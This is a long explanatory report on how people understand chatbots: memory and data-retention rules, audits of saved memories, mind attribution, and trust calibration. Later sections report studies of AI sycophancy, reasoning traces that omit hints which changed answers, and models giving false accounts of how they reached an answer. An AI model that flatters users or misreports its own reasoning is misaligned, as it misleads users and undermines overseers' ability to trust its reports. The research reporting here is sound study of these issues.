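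The tenant can usually read these notes in the settings, and so can anyone else who gets into the account. The newest version of ChatGPT's memory shows only a summary, which OpenAI says may leave things out. Deleting a chat does not always delete the notes made from it. To remove information from ChatGPT, the tenant has to delete both the saved memory and the chat it came from, and OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Deleting a chat in Claude does not delete the notes either. For Gemini, by contrast, Google tells users to delete a chat if they want the product to stop using it for personalisation. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the chatbot less likely to bring up a subject but does not delete the source.

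Even without a note, the product may find the sentence by searching old chats. If the tenant opens a new chat in October and asks for help with a letter to the landlord, the software may look for related passages, find the one about depression and add it to the new context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, the "RAG" in the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper. Claude can search past chats on paid plans, and it shows the user when it does. ChatGPT may list the sources it used below a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list can be incomplete. If the tenant turns off ChatGPT's use of past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from them for deletion within 30 days, but the chats themselves remain.

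### What the companies keep

The company also stores the conversation itself, whether or not the chatbot uses it again. The table gives the rules for personal accounts, taken from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *Use incognito chats*, and the pages on memory and privacy already mentioned. All were current in the second half of 2026.

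| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chats | Kept until the user deletes them | No fixed period; the user can delete them | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| After the user deletes a chat | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Chats that a human has reviewed stay for up to three years |
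| Temporary or incognito chats | Up to 30 days | 30 days | 72 hours |
| Use in training | If "Improve the model for everyone" is on | If the user allows it | If "Keep activity" is on |

Companies can keep some chats much longer than 30 days. Anthropic may keep a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the company's usage policy, and may keep the scores those systems gave it for up to seven years. OpenAI may keep chats longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already removed the link to the user's account. In 2025 a court order in a lawsuit by The New York Times made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted, which even users who understood the 30-day rule could not have predicted. OpenAI said it would comply while challenging the order.

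People may read the tenant's sentence too. Google says that human reviewers, including contractors, look at a sample of chats to judge the answers and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors. The tenant cannot delete a reviewed chat because the copy no longer belongs to any account. The copy still contains what the person wrote, and Google advises people not to type confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see.

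Pressing a feedback button can also extend how long a company stores a chat. If the tenant gives a reply a thumbs-down, Anthropic keeps the data associated with the feedback for five years. Google may collect up to the last 24 hours of chats along with feedback, even from someone who has turned off "Keep activity". It keeps what it reviews for up to three years. A tenant complaining about a bad answer might not expect to submit the sentence about depression with the complaint.

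The companies also differ in how they get permission to train on chats. OpenAI and Google tell people who object to turn off a setting. Anthropic (2025) required existing Claude users to choose whether to allow training by 8 October 2025 if they wanted to keep using Claude. If they allow it, Anthropic may keep their chats for up to five years in a form that it says no longer identifies them. Business accounts often have different rules, and OpenAI does not train on their content by default, so an employee who learns the rules at work could be wrong about the same chatbot at home.

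### What ChatGPT saved about people

Researchers can see what ChatGPT saved under its older memory system because users could download their histories and share them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) draws on the histories of 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, 65 of whom had saved memories, 2,050 in total. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examines 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

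Both audits found that ChatGPT saved nearly all of its memories without a request from the user, 96% in Dash and colleagues' audit and 95% in Zaman and Hoque's. To identify requests, the researchers searched the message before each memory for phrases such as "remember this", and Zaman and Hoque did so in several languages. This method would miss a user who wrote "From now on, call me Sam", so the true share is probably somewhat lower. But even if users had made four times as many requests as the searches caught, more than 80% of the memories would still have been unrequested.

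These figures conflict with how OpenAI has described the system. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement of a newer kind of memory, says the older one relied on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip. But the company's help pages at the time of the audits said that ChatGPT might also save useful details unasked. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT tells users when it saves a memory, but Zaman and Hoque found in their tests that the notice did not always appear. The company's statements gave some support to the belief that ChatGPT remembered only what users told it to remember, but it saved most memories without being told to.

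Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had said. The other 16% could still be true, because a note can be a reasonable inference. More than half of the notes contained something about the user's inner life, such as beliefs, wishes or feelings. One recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions. Even faithful notes can cause problems, for example by making a chatbot more likely to agree with an opinion the user once expressed.

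Both audits also looked for health information. Dash and colleagues found it in the memories of 35% of participants, while Zaman and Hoque classed 41% of all memories as health disclosures. The 41% figure is misleading. In 62% of those disclosures, the "health" information was the person's age, gender or occupation, and in another 17% it was a habit such as diet or exercise. The AI model that labelled the memories also gave 82% of them a score reserved for text with no personal health data, which contradicts the 41% figure.

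The two audits give similar figures on a narrower count. In Zaman and Hoque's data, 260 memories, or 3.7%, were mainly about symptoms or stigmatised conditions such as mental illness. Dash and colleagues' percentages imply that about 4% of their memories contained health information. Even a small share can affect many people, because the 65 users with memories had an average of 32 each. Neither figure is exact. Dash and colleagues also used an AI model to label memories, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

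Zaman and Hoque argue that memory disproportionately keeps the most serious health details, but their figures mostly show the opposite. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in people's chats but 4% of those saved to memory, and the share for stigmatised conditions fell from 8% to 5%. OpenAI's training against saving health details may therefore have had some effect, though it clearly did not stop the practice.

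Another problem is that memories can become outdated. In one of the paper's examples, which the researchers altered to protect the user, a memory recorded a persistent dry cough and a low evening fever as things the user "experiences". A cough may last two weeks, but the note had no end date. Similarly, a note that the tenant is off work with depression could remain after the tenant has recovered and gone back to work.

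The audits describe a system that OpenAI has since replaced for most users. The newer system builds a summary from many chats in the background, and the company says it updates details over time, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. That could keep a temporary cough from being remembered as a permanent one. But Zaman and Hoque report that downloaded histories no longer seem to contain individual memories, so researchers can't easily repeat the audits to check.

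### "It remembers everything"

This belief is partly about what the company stores and partly about what the chatbot uses. The part about storage is close to the truth for ordinary chats. OpenAI keeps them until the user deletes them, so it may hold years of conversations from a ChatGPT user who never deletes any. Google keeps Gemini chats for about 18 months by default.

The claim about use is wrong. OpenAI says that memory does not retain every detail and that ChatGPT does not search a person's history for every reply. Dash and colleagues studied only conversations in which ChatGPT saved at least one memory, and found that it saved one after about 9% of the users' messages. The rate across all conversations must therefore have been lower. A person who relies on the chatbot to remember a food allergy they mentioned last year may get a recipe that contains that food.

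Users can't easily tell from a chatbot's replies what information about them it is using. For *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) asked 20 people at an American university to build a personal website with their own ChatGPT accounts. Thirteen noticed that ChatGPT had personalised the content, for example by filling in their professional skills, but nobody mentioned personalised design or code. They suggest that changes to design and code are harder to notice, and cite a separate experiment in the paper in which changing only the name and age in a request altered the websites' colours and code.

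But that experiment deliberately excluded memory. In the study with real accounts, the three people who specified no colours all got blue and white, the usual default, so there may have been no personalised design to notice. The study supports the more modest conclusion that people recognise memory when a chatbot repeats a fact about them, and that this tells them little about what else it has stored or used.

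### "It forgets when I close the chat"

The people in Zhang and colleagues' study who believed this had good reason to. It was true of ChatGPT's context, and until April 2024 it was true of everything the model could draw on from a user's earlier chats. The programmers in O'Brien and colleagues' logs who asked the chatbot about their last conversation were wrong to expect it to remember at that time. Many people who ask ChatGPT the same question today will get an answer based on their earlier chats.

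OpenAI has changed the feature three times since then. In April 2024 it introduced saved memories, which let notes carry over from one chat to the next. In April 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as the saved notes. In June 2026 it began replacing the list of notes with the background summary. Someone who correctly understood ChatGPT's memory in 2023 and never checked again would have been wrong about more of it after each change.

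The belief also affects how people use the product. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants started a new chat when the chatbot got stuck on a bad instruction. This often works because it still clears the context. But if the product has saved the instruction as a preference, it may add that preference to the new chat, and the user will see the same mistake without knowing why. Users can avoid this by starting the new chat with memory off, which ChatGPT allows in an unpersonalised temporary chat and Claude in any new chat.

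The belief that a chatbot forgets has always been wrong if it means that the company keeps no record. Closing a chat deletes nothing, and companies keep a copy of even temporary chats for 72 hours or 30 days. OpenAI says that, even with memory off, it may make limited use of a person's past context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. If someone wrote about feeling suicidal in one chat, a later reply might therefore take that into account despite the setting.

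Deletion rules also change. Under Claude's older memory system, which Anthropic says only a small number of organisations still use, deleting a conversation also removes it from memory. Under the current system, the notes remain after the conversation is deleted. A careful user who once read the help page and has deleted private chats ever since may now be leaving notes behind. The product gives no obvious sign of this, because the chat disappears from the screen under both systems.

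### "It learns from me"

A model's weights don't change during a chat, and they are the same for every user. If a tenant tells a chatbot that they are behind on rent, and their landlord asks the same chatbot that evening about tenants who fall behind, the tenant's message has no effect on the reply.

A chatbot can act on a correction even though its model doesn't change, so people understandably think it has learned from them. If a tenant says, "My landlord is a woman, not a man," the chatbot will probably write "she" for the rest of the conversation, because the correction is now in the context. If the product saves a note, it will also write "she" next week. The tenant's theory that the chatbot has learned something predicts its replies well enough until the tenant deletes the note or moves to another account.

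Later training can make the belief true in another sense. If the settings allow it, the company may train a new version of the model on the conversation, and everyone then uses that version. OpenAI says that it may train on remembered information as well as chats. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study feared that their words would enter a shared model. This can happen, but it happens after the chat, and saved memory does not depend on it.

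What the model learns from one chat is also likely to be less personal than people fear. Google's reviewers, for instance, suggest better answers so that later models respond better to similar questions. The tenant's conversation might teach a model to mention rent assistance sooner when someone writes about illness. The passages that models reproduce word for word are mostly famous or often repeated, so they are much less likely to reproduce a sentence that appears once. The risk is higher for a detail the user types repeatedly.

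Under Anthropic's rules, deleting a chat keeps it out of a model's training only if the user deletes it before that training begins. Suppose, with invented dates, that the tenant has allowed Anthropic to train on Claude chats and the company begins training a model on 1 March. Deleting the chat in February would keep it out, but if the tenant waits until April, the chat disappears from the account at once and from the company's ordinary storage within 30 days, yet stays in the training already under way. Turning off the training setting in April wouldn't remove it from that training either. When Anthropic introduced its current terms in 2025, it applied them to new chats and to old ones that users resumed, so a person who allowed training and then added a question to an old conversation could make that conversation available for training too.

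## Where do lay theories come from, and why do they credit chatbots with minds?

Many people have a theory of chatbots before they use one. In Pew's February 2026 survey, reported by Gottfried and colleagues, 87% of American adults had heard at least a little about chatbots but 51% did not use them, so at least 38% had heard of chatbots without using them. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report a similar pattern from late 2024. In a sample of 1,099 Americans chosen to match the census, 34% had discussed robots or AI with friends or family, and 29% had ever had a conversation with one.

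### Older machines, films and metaphors

People base their theories of chatbots on machines they already know. The belief that chatbots follow a script fits the older chatbots on company websites, and the belief that they are built to hold attention probably comes from social media. For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 British and American ChatGPT users in early 2024. Four described ChatGPT as a tool that mines or scrapes the internet, which is roughly how a search engine collects its material.

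Films probably influence lay theories too, though the evidence is thin. When Pew asked what technology first comes to mind for AI, 8% named robots or science fiction, including "The Terminator" and "2001: A Space Odyssey". The question was about AI in general, so the answers are weak evidence of what people believe about ChatGPT.

Earlier studies found that people also compare AI systems to tools and to genies. People who think of a chatbot as a tool tend to blame themselves for a bad result, while those who think of it as a genie expect it to understand a request and perhaps twist it.

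### Companies, news and friends

AI companies describe their products inconsistently. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic has begun to assess whether its models could have welfare that matters, while Microsoft's head of AI has called such research "premature, and frankly dangerous". The public mostly sees these statements in headlines, such as The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Suggests AI Model May Be Conscious Amid Growing Public Distrust* (2026). Nobody seems to have measured how much one such headline changes readers' beliefs.

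Three of the people Zhan and colleagues interviewed said the media, friends or family affected how far they trusted ChatGPT. Another interviewee, a chef, knew her friends used it for more advanced tasks than she did. She concluded that there was "nothing wrong with the machine" and that her own lack of knowledge was holding her back. She was also the only interviewee who thought ChatGPT's information came entirely from what users typed.

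### Trial and error

Using a chatbot can correct a user's theory of it if the user can see what went wrong. A university lecturer told Zhan and colleagues that she began checking ChatGPT's answers only after she caught a mistake. Among others who tried correcting it, four said its answers improved and five said they did not. Just telling ChatGPT that it was wrong did not work for them, and every improvement came after the user gave specific instructions. Some users could therefore learn this useful rule without knowing how ChatGPT works.

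Users learn much less from trial and error when they cannot check the result. One solicitor said he would take ChatGPT's answer "as the truth" on unfamiliar subjects. In O'Brien and colleagues' logs, the chatbot invented summaries of web pages, and users may even have learned a false theory of what it could do as a result.

### Three videos about the same technology

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues tested whether descriptions of language models change what people believe about them. In November 2024 they recruited American adults without specialist knowledge of AI, and included 470 in the analysis. About a quarter watched no video. The rest watched one of three videos, each under five minutes, with the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and short account of how models learn from data.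 One video presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text. Another presented them as tools and explained which tasks they suit, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own.

Everyone then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. A statistical procedure sorted the 40 into three groups. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

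| What people rated | Companion video | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, including beliefs, intentions and self-awareness | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| How human-like language models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The five-minute companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each, a clear effect for such a short video. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five of the 40 capacities that the video had mentioned. Still, the average emotional rating stayed near the bottom of the scale, so most viewers continued to doubt that language models have beliefs or intentions.

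The machine and tool videos did not change these ratings, so a short explanation of the mechanism did not make people see less of a mind. But people who watched any video were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47). The videos may have made them surer of a theory they already held. Seeing more of a mind did not go with more trust. People who watched the companion video trusted language models' output less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

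In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of reliance. Each person answered eight obscure questions with two possible answers, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Before answering, they read a reply from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were right. Half of the right replies and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that diving was possible and then that it was completely banned.

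The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but the videos made no significant difference to how often people gave Theta's answer, which was between 74% and 77% of the time in every group. Contradictions had a much larger effect, with people following 85% of the consistent replies and 62% of the contradictory ones. The gap was wider among those who had watched the machine video, at 87% and 57%.

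The machine video therefore made people more cautious when Theta contradicted itself. This caution could not by itself make them more accurate in the experiment, because Theta's contradictory replies were right as often as its consistent ones. Participants had few other ways to judge the replies, since the researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer. They followed Theta slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right, though the difference was not statistically significant. Outside the experiment, a contradiction is probably a better warning sign.

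Some people answered Theta's questions before rating mental capacities, and others answered them afterwards. Among those who had watched the companion video, people who answered the questions first gave a lower cognitive rating (5.4) than those who answered them afterwards (5.8). The tool group showed a similar drop, but there was no significant effect across all four groups. This is weak evidence that using an unreliable chatbot can undo some of the effect of a flattering description.

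Chen and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Pauketat and colleagues gave the same survey to a Prolific sample and a nationally representative sample, and 64% of the Prolific sample had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample. The average ratings in the video experiment may therefore not match the public's. The comparison between videos is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

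### How many people think ChatGPT has experiences?

*Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2023) reports the best-known figure, from a survey of 300 US residents. Two-thirds thought ChatGPT was capable of at least some degree of conscious experience, and 33% thought it was not capable of any. People who used such systems more tended to attribute more consciousness to them.

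The University of Waterloo's press notice *Is AI conscious?* answered "Most people say yes", and Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* gave a similar impression. Both headlines overstate the finding, because a person who thinks ChatGPT is very slightly conscious has not simply said yes. The Live Science article adds that non-experts may mean something different by "consciousness" than neuroscientists do.

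In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people to rate ChatGPT's consciousness from 1 to 100, about thirteen months after the first survey. This time 43% said it had none. A majority still gave it some, but the median rating was only 6. The average was 21.5 because a minority gave much higher ratings.

The share who saw no consciousness had risen by ten points, but the second survey also included a task in which people could take ChatGPT's advice. That task probably doesn't explain the rise, since people who did it before giving their ratings saw slightly more consciousness than those who did it afterwards.

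In May 2024 Dreksler and colleagues asked 825 American adults for the probability that any AI system already had subjective experience, which they defined to include perceiving and feeling. The median answer was 5%, compared with 1% among 582 AI researchers. The survey by Pauketat and colleagues asked whether sentient robots or AIs already exist. In the nationally representative sample, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure.

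These results conflict less than they seem to. Someone who thinks there is a small chance that ChatGPT feels something might rate it 5 out of 100, which would count them among the majority who see some consciousness in it. The same person could truthfully answer "no" or "not sure" when asked whether sentient AI exists. About one in six Americans answered that question with a definite yes.

People may also feel that a chatbot has a mind without believing it. In the *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, an international survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 36.3% of respondents had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. The question combines two experiences, and a person can feel understood by a reply without thinking the chatbot has a mind.

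### What makes a chatbot seem to have a mind?

*AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes a survey in which a chatbot's self-reflection and emotional expression had more effect than its apparent knowledge on how conscious people thought it was. People also disagreed about what these cues meant, so the same remark could make a chatbot seem more conscious to some and less conscious to others.

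According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026), a chatbot seems more conscious when it uses phrases such as "I might be wrong", takes an emotional tone or refers to a personal past. Developers have good reason to train a model to admit uncertainty, but the admission can make the model sound like someone examining their own thoughts. Even people with technical training can get this impression. In 2022 a Google engineer said that LaMDA, an unreleased Google chatbot, was sentient, citing its apparent ability to discuss emotions and self-awareness. Google and most scientists disagreed.

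Some people may also believe a chatbot has a mind because of what it says about itself. Agnew, the research director at CIP, lists participants' replies from CIP's research. Thirty-nine people endorsed the reply "When he says he understands human feelings".

Competence can suggest a mind as well. Most of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on the list that most AI researchers thought required it. A person who believes that good counselling requires feelings, and who then gets good advice from a chatbot, can logically conclude that it has feelings, but the premise is doubtful. Lin would say that this person has confused competence with agency.

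Everyday language makes such beliefs hard to measure. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review that found people consistently describe machines as having beliefs and goals while acknowledging that machines have neither. The chef who spoke to Zhan and colleagues said that ChatGPT "seemed to get confused" when she gave it more instructions for an image, but she may have meant only that the images got worse.

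### Is a false answer a lie?

Zhan and colleagues also surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States. They chose people who said they had received deceptive answers and asked them what kinds they had received.

| Kind of answer | Share who reported it |
| --- | --- |
| Oversimplified | 54% |
| Outdated | 47% |
| Factually wrong | 40% |
| Misleading in what it implied | 27% |
| Made up | 16% |

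The survey cannot show how many people would call a false answer deception unprompted, because the researchers supplied the word and the categories. Many people would not call an oversimplified answer deceptive. When asked who was responsible, 50% named ChatGPT's designers or creators, 21% named ChatGPT itself and 10% named the users. Similarly, Shi and colleagues' participants mostly blamed the company when a chatbot falsely claimed to be a counsellor.

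Nine of the 12 people interviewed said that ChatGPT lacks consciousness and so does not deceive on purpose. A robotics engineer said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." Only one person, a civil servant, held ChatGPT solely responsible, because he dealt directly with it and did not think about anyone else's involvement.

Fewer people could say why the false answers appeared. Half the interviewees found them strange and had no explanation. Three thought that ChatGPT tries to produce something that sounds right whatever the question, which is close to the truth. One suspected that it misreads certain words, and another that its training data contained errors. Both can happen, but a model can also give false answers without either, such as an invented year for the opening of a small-town library.

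Zhan and colleagues use the term "banal deception" for cases like this, in which a false answer misleads people because they tend to trust its form, even though nothing intended to mislead them. They contrast it with human-like deception, in which someone tries to make another person believe what the deceiver thinks is false. They argue that language models cannot deceive in this human-like way because the models lack the necessary reasoning and planning. This argument is less convincing now, since current models can plan and carry out tasks that take many steps.

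Sycophancy is a harder case than the library. If a model answers a neutral question correctly but gives the wrong answer after the user states an opinion, it was able to answer correctly. A person who did this would be telling a white lie, but we can't tell from the change in a model's answers whether anything inside it resembles an intention to mislead.

### What goes into the answer to "why did you say that?"

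Suppose a chatbot tells the tenant that they will probably get the deposit back, and the tenant asks why it said so. The model writes its explanation the same way it wrote the first answer, one token at a time from the text in its context. It learned what explanations look like from those people have written, and it may also have learned from fine-tuning to say particular things about itself.

While it writes, the model can draw on the internal states it computed for the earlier text as well as the text itself, so it could in principle report some of those states accurately. But ordinary training does little to encourage accurate reports. Raters cannot compare an explanation with what happened inside the network, so they will tend to reward one that sounds sensible. The chatbot will probably explain its answer to the tenant by citing wear and tear, without mentioning that raters liked reassuring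 answers.

Such explanations can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method people learn at school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

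The written reasoning of newer models can leave things out too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Models can sometimes report an internal state correctly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added it to the model's calculations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an inserted thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never claimed to notice one when Lindsey had added nothing.

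Another of Lindsey's tests is closer to the tenant's question. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the matching concept to the model's earlier internal states, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. Its answer about whether it had meant the word therefore depended on its earlier internal states, but the reason it gave was still false.

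Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss a more recent finding by Gurnee and colleagues that a language model has a "reportable" set of internal states in a band of its middle layers. If so, how accurately a model explains its answer may depend on whether the relevant step passed through those states. A user can't tell whether it did, so the tenant would learn more by asking the same question in a new chat with one detail changed than from the model's explanation.

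### When it helps to say what a chatbot wants

Explaining a chatbot's behaviour by its intentions, as in "It wants to please me", can predict that behaviour well. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) points out that a person can guess what ChatGPT will say by treating it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant with matching beliefs and goals. Working out the same reply from the model's weights would require billions of numbers and a data centre.

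Such an explanation fails when the chatbot doesn't act as a person with those aims would. A librarian who wanted to help would admit to not knowing what year the small-town library opened, but a chatbot may confidently give one. If ChatGPT had been confused, as the chef thought, clearer instructions should have helped, but each addition made the picture worse.

People who reject all talk of intentions often say that a chatbot only does what it is told, which also leads them to make wrong predictions. For example, GPT-4o still tended to validate users when Ibrahim and colleagues told it to be neutral, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have asked for a model that would praise a soggy-cereal café. Training produces tendencies that neither the user nor the company requested, and a chatbot can act on them without being conscious. Much of the public seems to accept that chatbots could act in ways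 nobody requested. In a September 2026 poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Philosophers disagree about what the success of these explanations proves. One argument, which *Three frameworks for AI mentality* traces to Jerry Fodor, is that we can predict human behaviour so well from beliefs and desires because people really have them. If the same method works for chatbots, perhaps they have beliefs and desires too. An opposing view is that the model is playing a role. An audience can predict what Hamlet will do from Hamlet's beliefs, although the actor doesn't share them.

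Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who also worked on the 2025 survey, argues that the companion a user seems to meet in a chatbot is an illusion. Data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might each process a different step of one conversation, and only the written record connects the steps. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that the companion exists in the exchange between the user and the model, so it can survive a change of computer.

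Keeling and Street rely on Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern", which holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them gives a shorter description that still predicts its behaviour accurately and reliably. They admit that predictive success alone is not enough. Two people playing Dungeons & Dragons might voice a ruthless queen and a rambling bard, and an onlooker could predict much of the game from the characters' wishes. But the characters don't count as extra minds, because the two players' own minds explain the game more simply. Keeling and Street argue that a conversation with a chatbot can't be explained equally well without the character. They claim only that their position is plausible.

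Even if Keeling and Street are right, the character might feel nothing, and they take no position on whether it is conscious. Dehaene and Naccache see close similarities between the model that Gurnee and colleagues studied and the "global workspace", which in their theory makes information conscious by making it available across the human brain. They also stress differences, including in the model's sense of self. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that neither experts nor the public know whether AI systems could soon be conscious. It points out that in 2017 Dehaene, the leading advocate of perhaps the leading scientific theory of consciousness, suggested with two colleagues that a few changes could make self-driving cars conscious. He may be wrong about the cars, but his view makes it hard to call machine consciousness obviously impossible.

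## Do mistaken theories lead people to misplace their trust?

A person can be wrong about how a chatbot works and still trust it about as much as its accuracy warrants. Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a chatbot's answers and how often those answers are right. It can fail because people trust a chatbot too much or too little overall, or because they trust it the right amount on average but cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones.

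Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One user accepts every answer. Three others each have time to check 30 answers, and checking always leads them to the right one. How much checking improves their results depends on which 30 they choose.

| What the user does | Wrong answers caught | Right answers at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts all 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Checks 30 at random | 6 on average | 86 |
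| Checks 30 that seem doubtful, and 18 of them are wrong | 18 | 98 |
| Checks 30 that seem doubtful, but only 2 of them are wrong | 2 | 82 |

All three checkers accept 70 answers unchecked, so by a simple count they trust the chatbot equally, but the best ends up with 16 more right answers than the worst. Knowing the chatbot's overall accuracy would not close this gap. A user who knew that 20 answers were wrong and threw out 20 at random would, on average, discard 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. A lay theory improves on this only if it helps the user decide which answers to doubt.

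### How far people say they trust chatbots

For *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Each person rated how much they trusted chatbots and five other sources on two of six topics.

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public services | 71% | 24% |
| Climate change | 70% | 24% |
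| Legal matters | 69% | 19% |
| Health | 67% | 18% |
| Elections | 63% | 16% |
| Personal relationships | 38% | 10% |

On every topic, people trusted chatbots more than newspapers, television and social media, but less than experts and online search. Regular use was the strongest predictor of trust. People who used a chatbot at least once a week had 3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting it, depending on the topic. Good experiences may have built their trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have used them more.

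These figures are probably too high for the British public as a whole. The sample came from Prolific, and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. The figures also don't show whether the trust was misplaced, which would require comparing people's trust with the accuracy of the answers. "Somewhat" may be the right amount of trust in a chatbot that answers four out of five legal questions correctly.

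### What people think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, made that comparison with 301 Americans, who each judged 40 answers. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old models. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave its chosen answer. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants read the question and the model's explanation, without seeing these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

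The researchers used a separate measure for each kind of failure. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and the share of right answers in each group, giving larger groups more weight. In the 100-answer example, a user who gives every answer a 95% chance of being right has an error of 15 points, and one who gives every answer 80% has an error of zero, though neither distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. To measure that ability, the researchers used the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

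The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on this second measure, while people's estimates scored about 0.6. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it did not reach the reader. People also had a larger calibration error than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated how many answers were right.

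The size of that overconfidence partly reflects the researchers' deliberate choice to include many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would look overconfident on these questions even if their trust were reasonable in daily life. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at picking out the wrong answers.

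In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations, which were typically 115 words when long and 34 when short. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People who can explain an answer at length often know the subject, but a model can write a long explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

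Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models, but researchers have tested how well these models report their own confidence. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, their stated confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found the same for all eight models it tested on MMMU-Pro, a hard set of questions that involve images. Even Claude Sonnet 5 was about 10 points too confident, and the worst model was off by almost 60. Answers with higher stated confidence were more often right, though, so stated confidence is useful for ranking answers.

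Users also cannot assume that a more capable model's stated confidence will be more reliable. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always do better than older ones. Two models outperformed the human tester. None of these tests measured how people respond to the stated confidence, but anyone who takes a chatbot's "95% sure" literally will often trust it too much, even if they understand how it produces text.

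### What one answer suggests about the next

Users usually see only a few of a chatbot's answers on any subject, so they have to generalise from those. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations across 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

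People left their estimate unchanged for most randomly paired questions. They did not, for example, treat knowledge of a television sitcom as evidence of skill in arithmetic. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so mistakes seem to affect people's expectations more than successes do.

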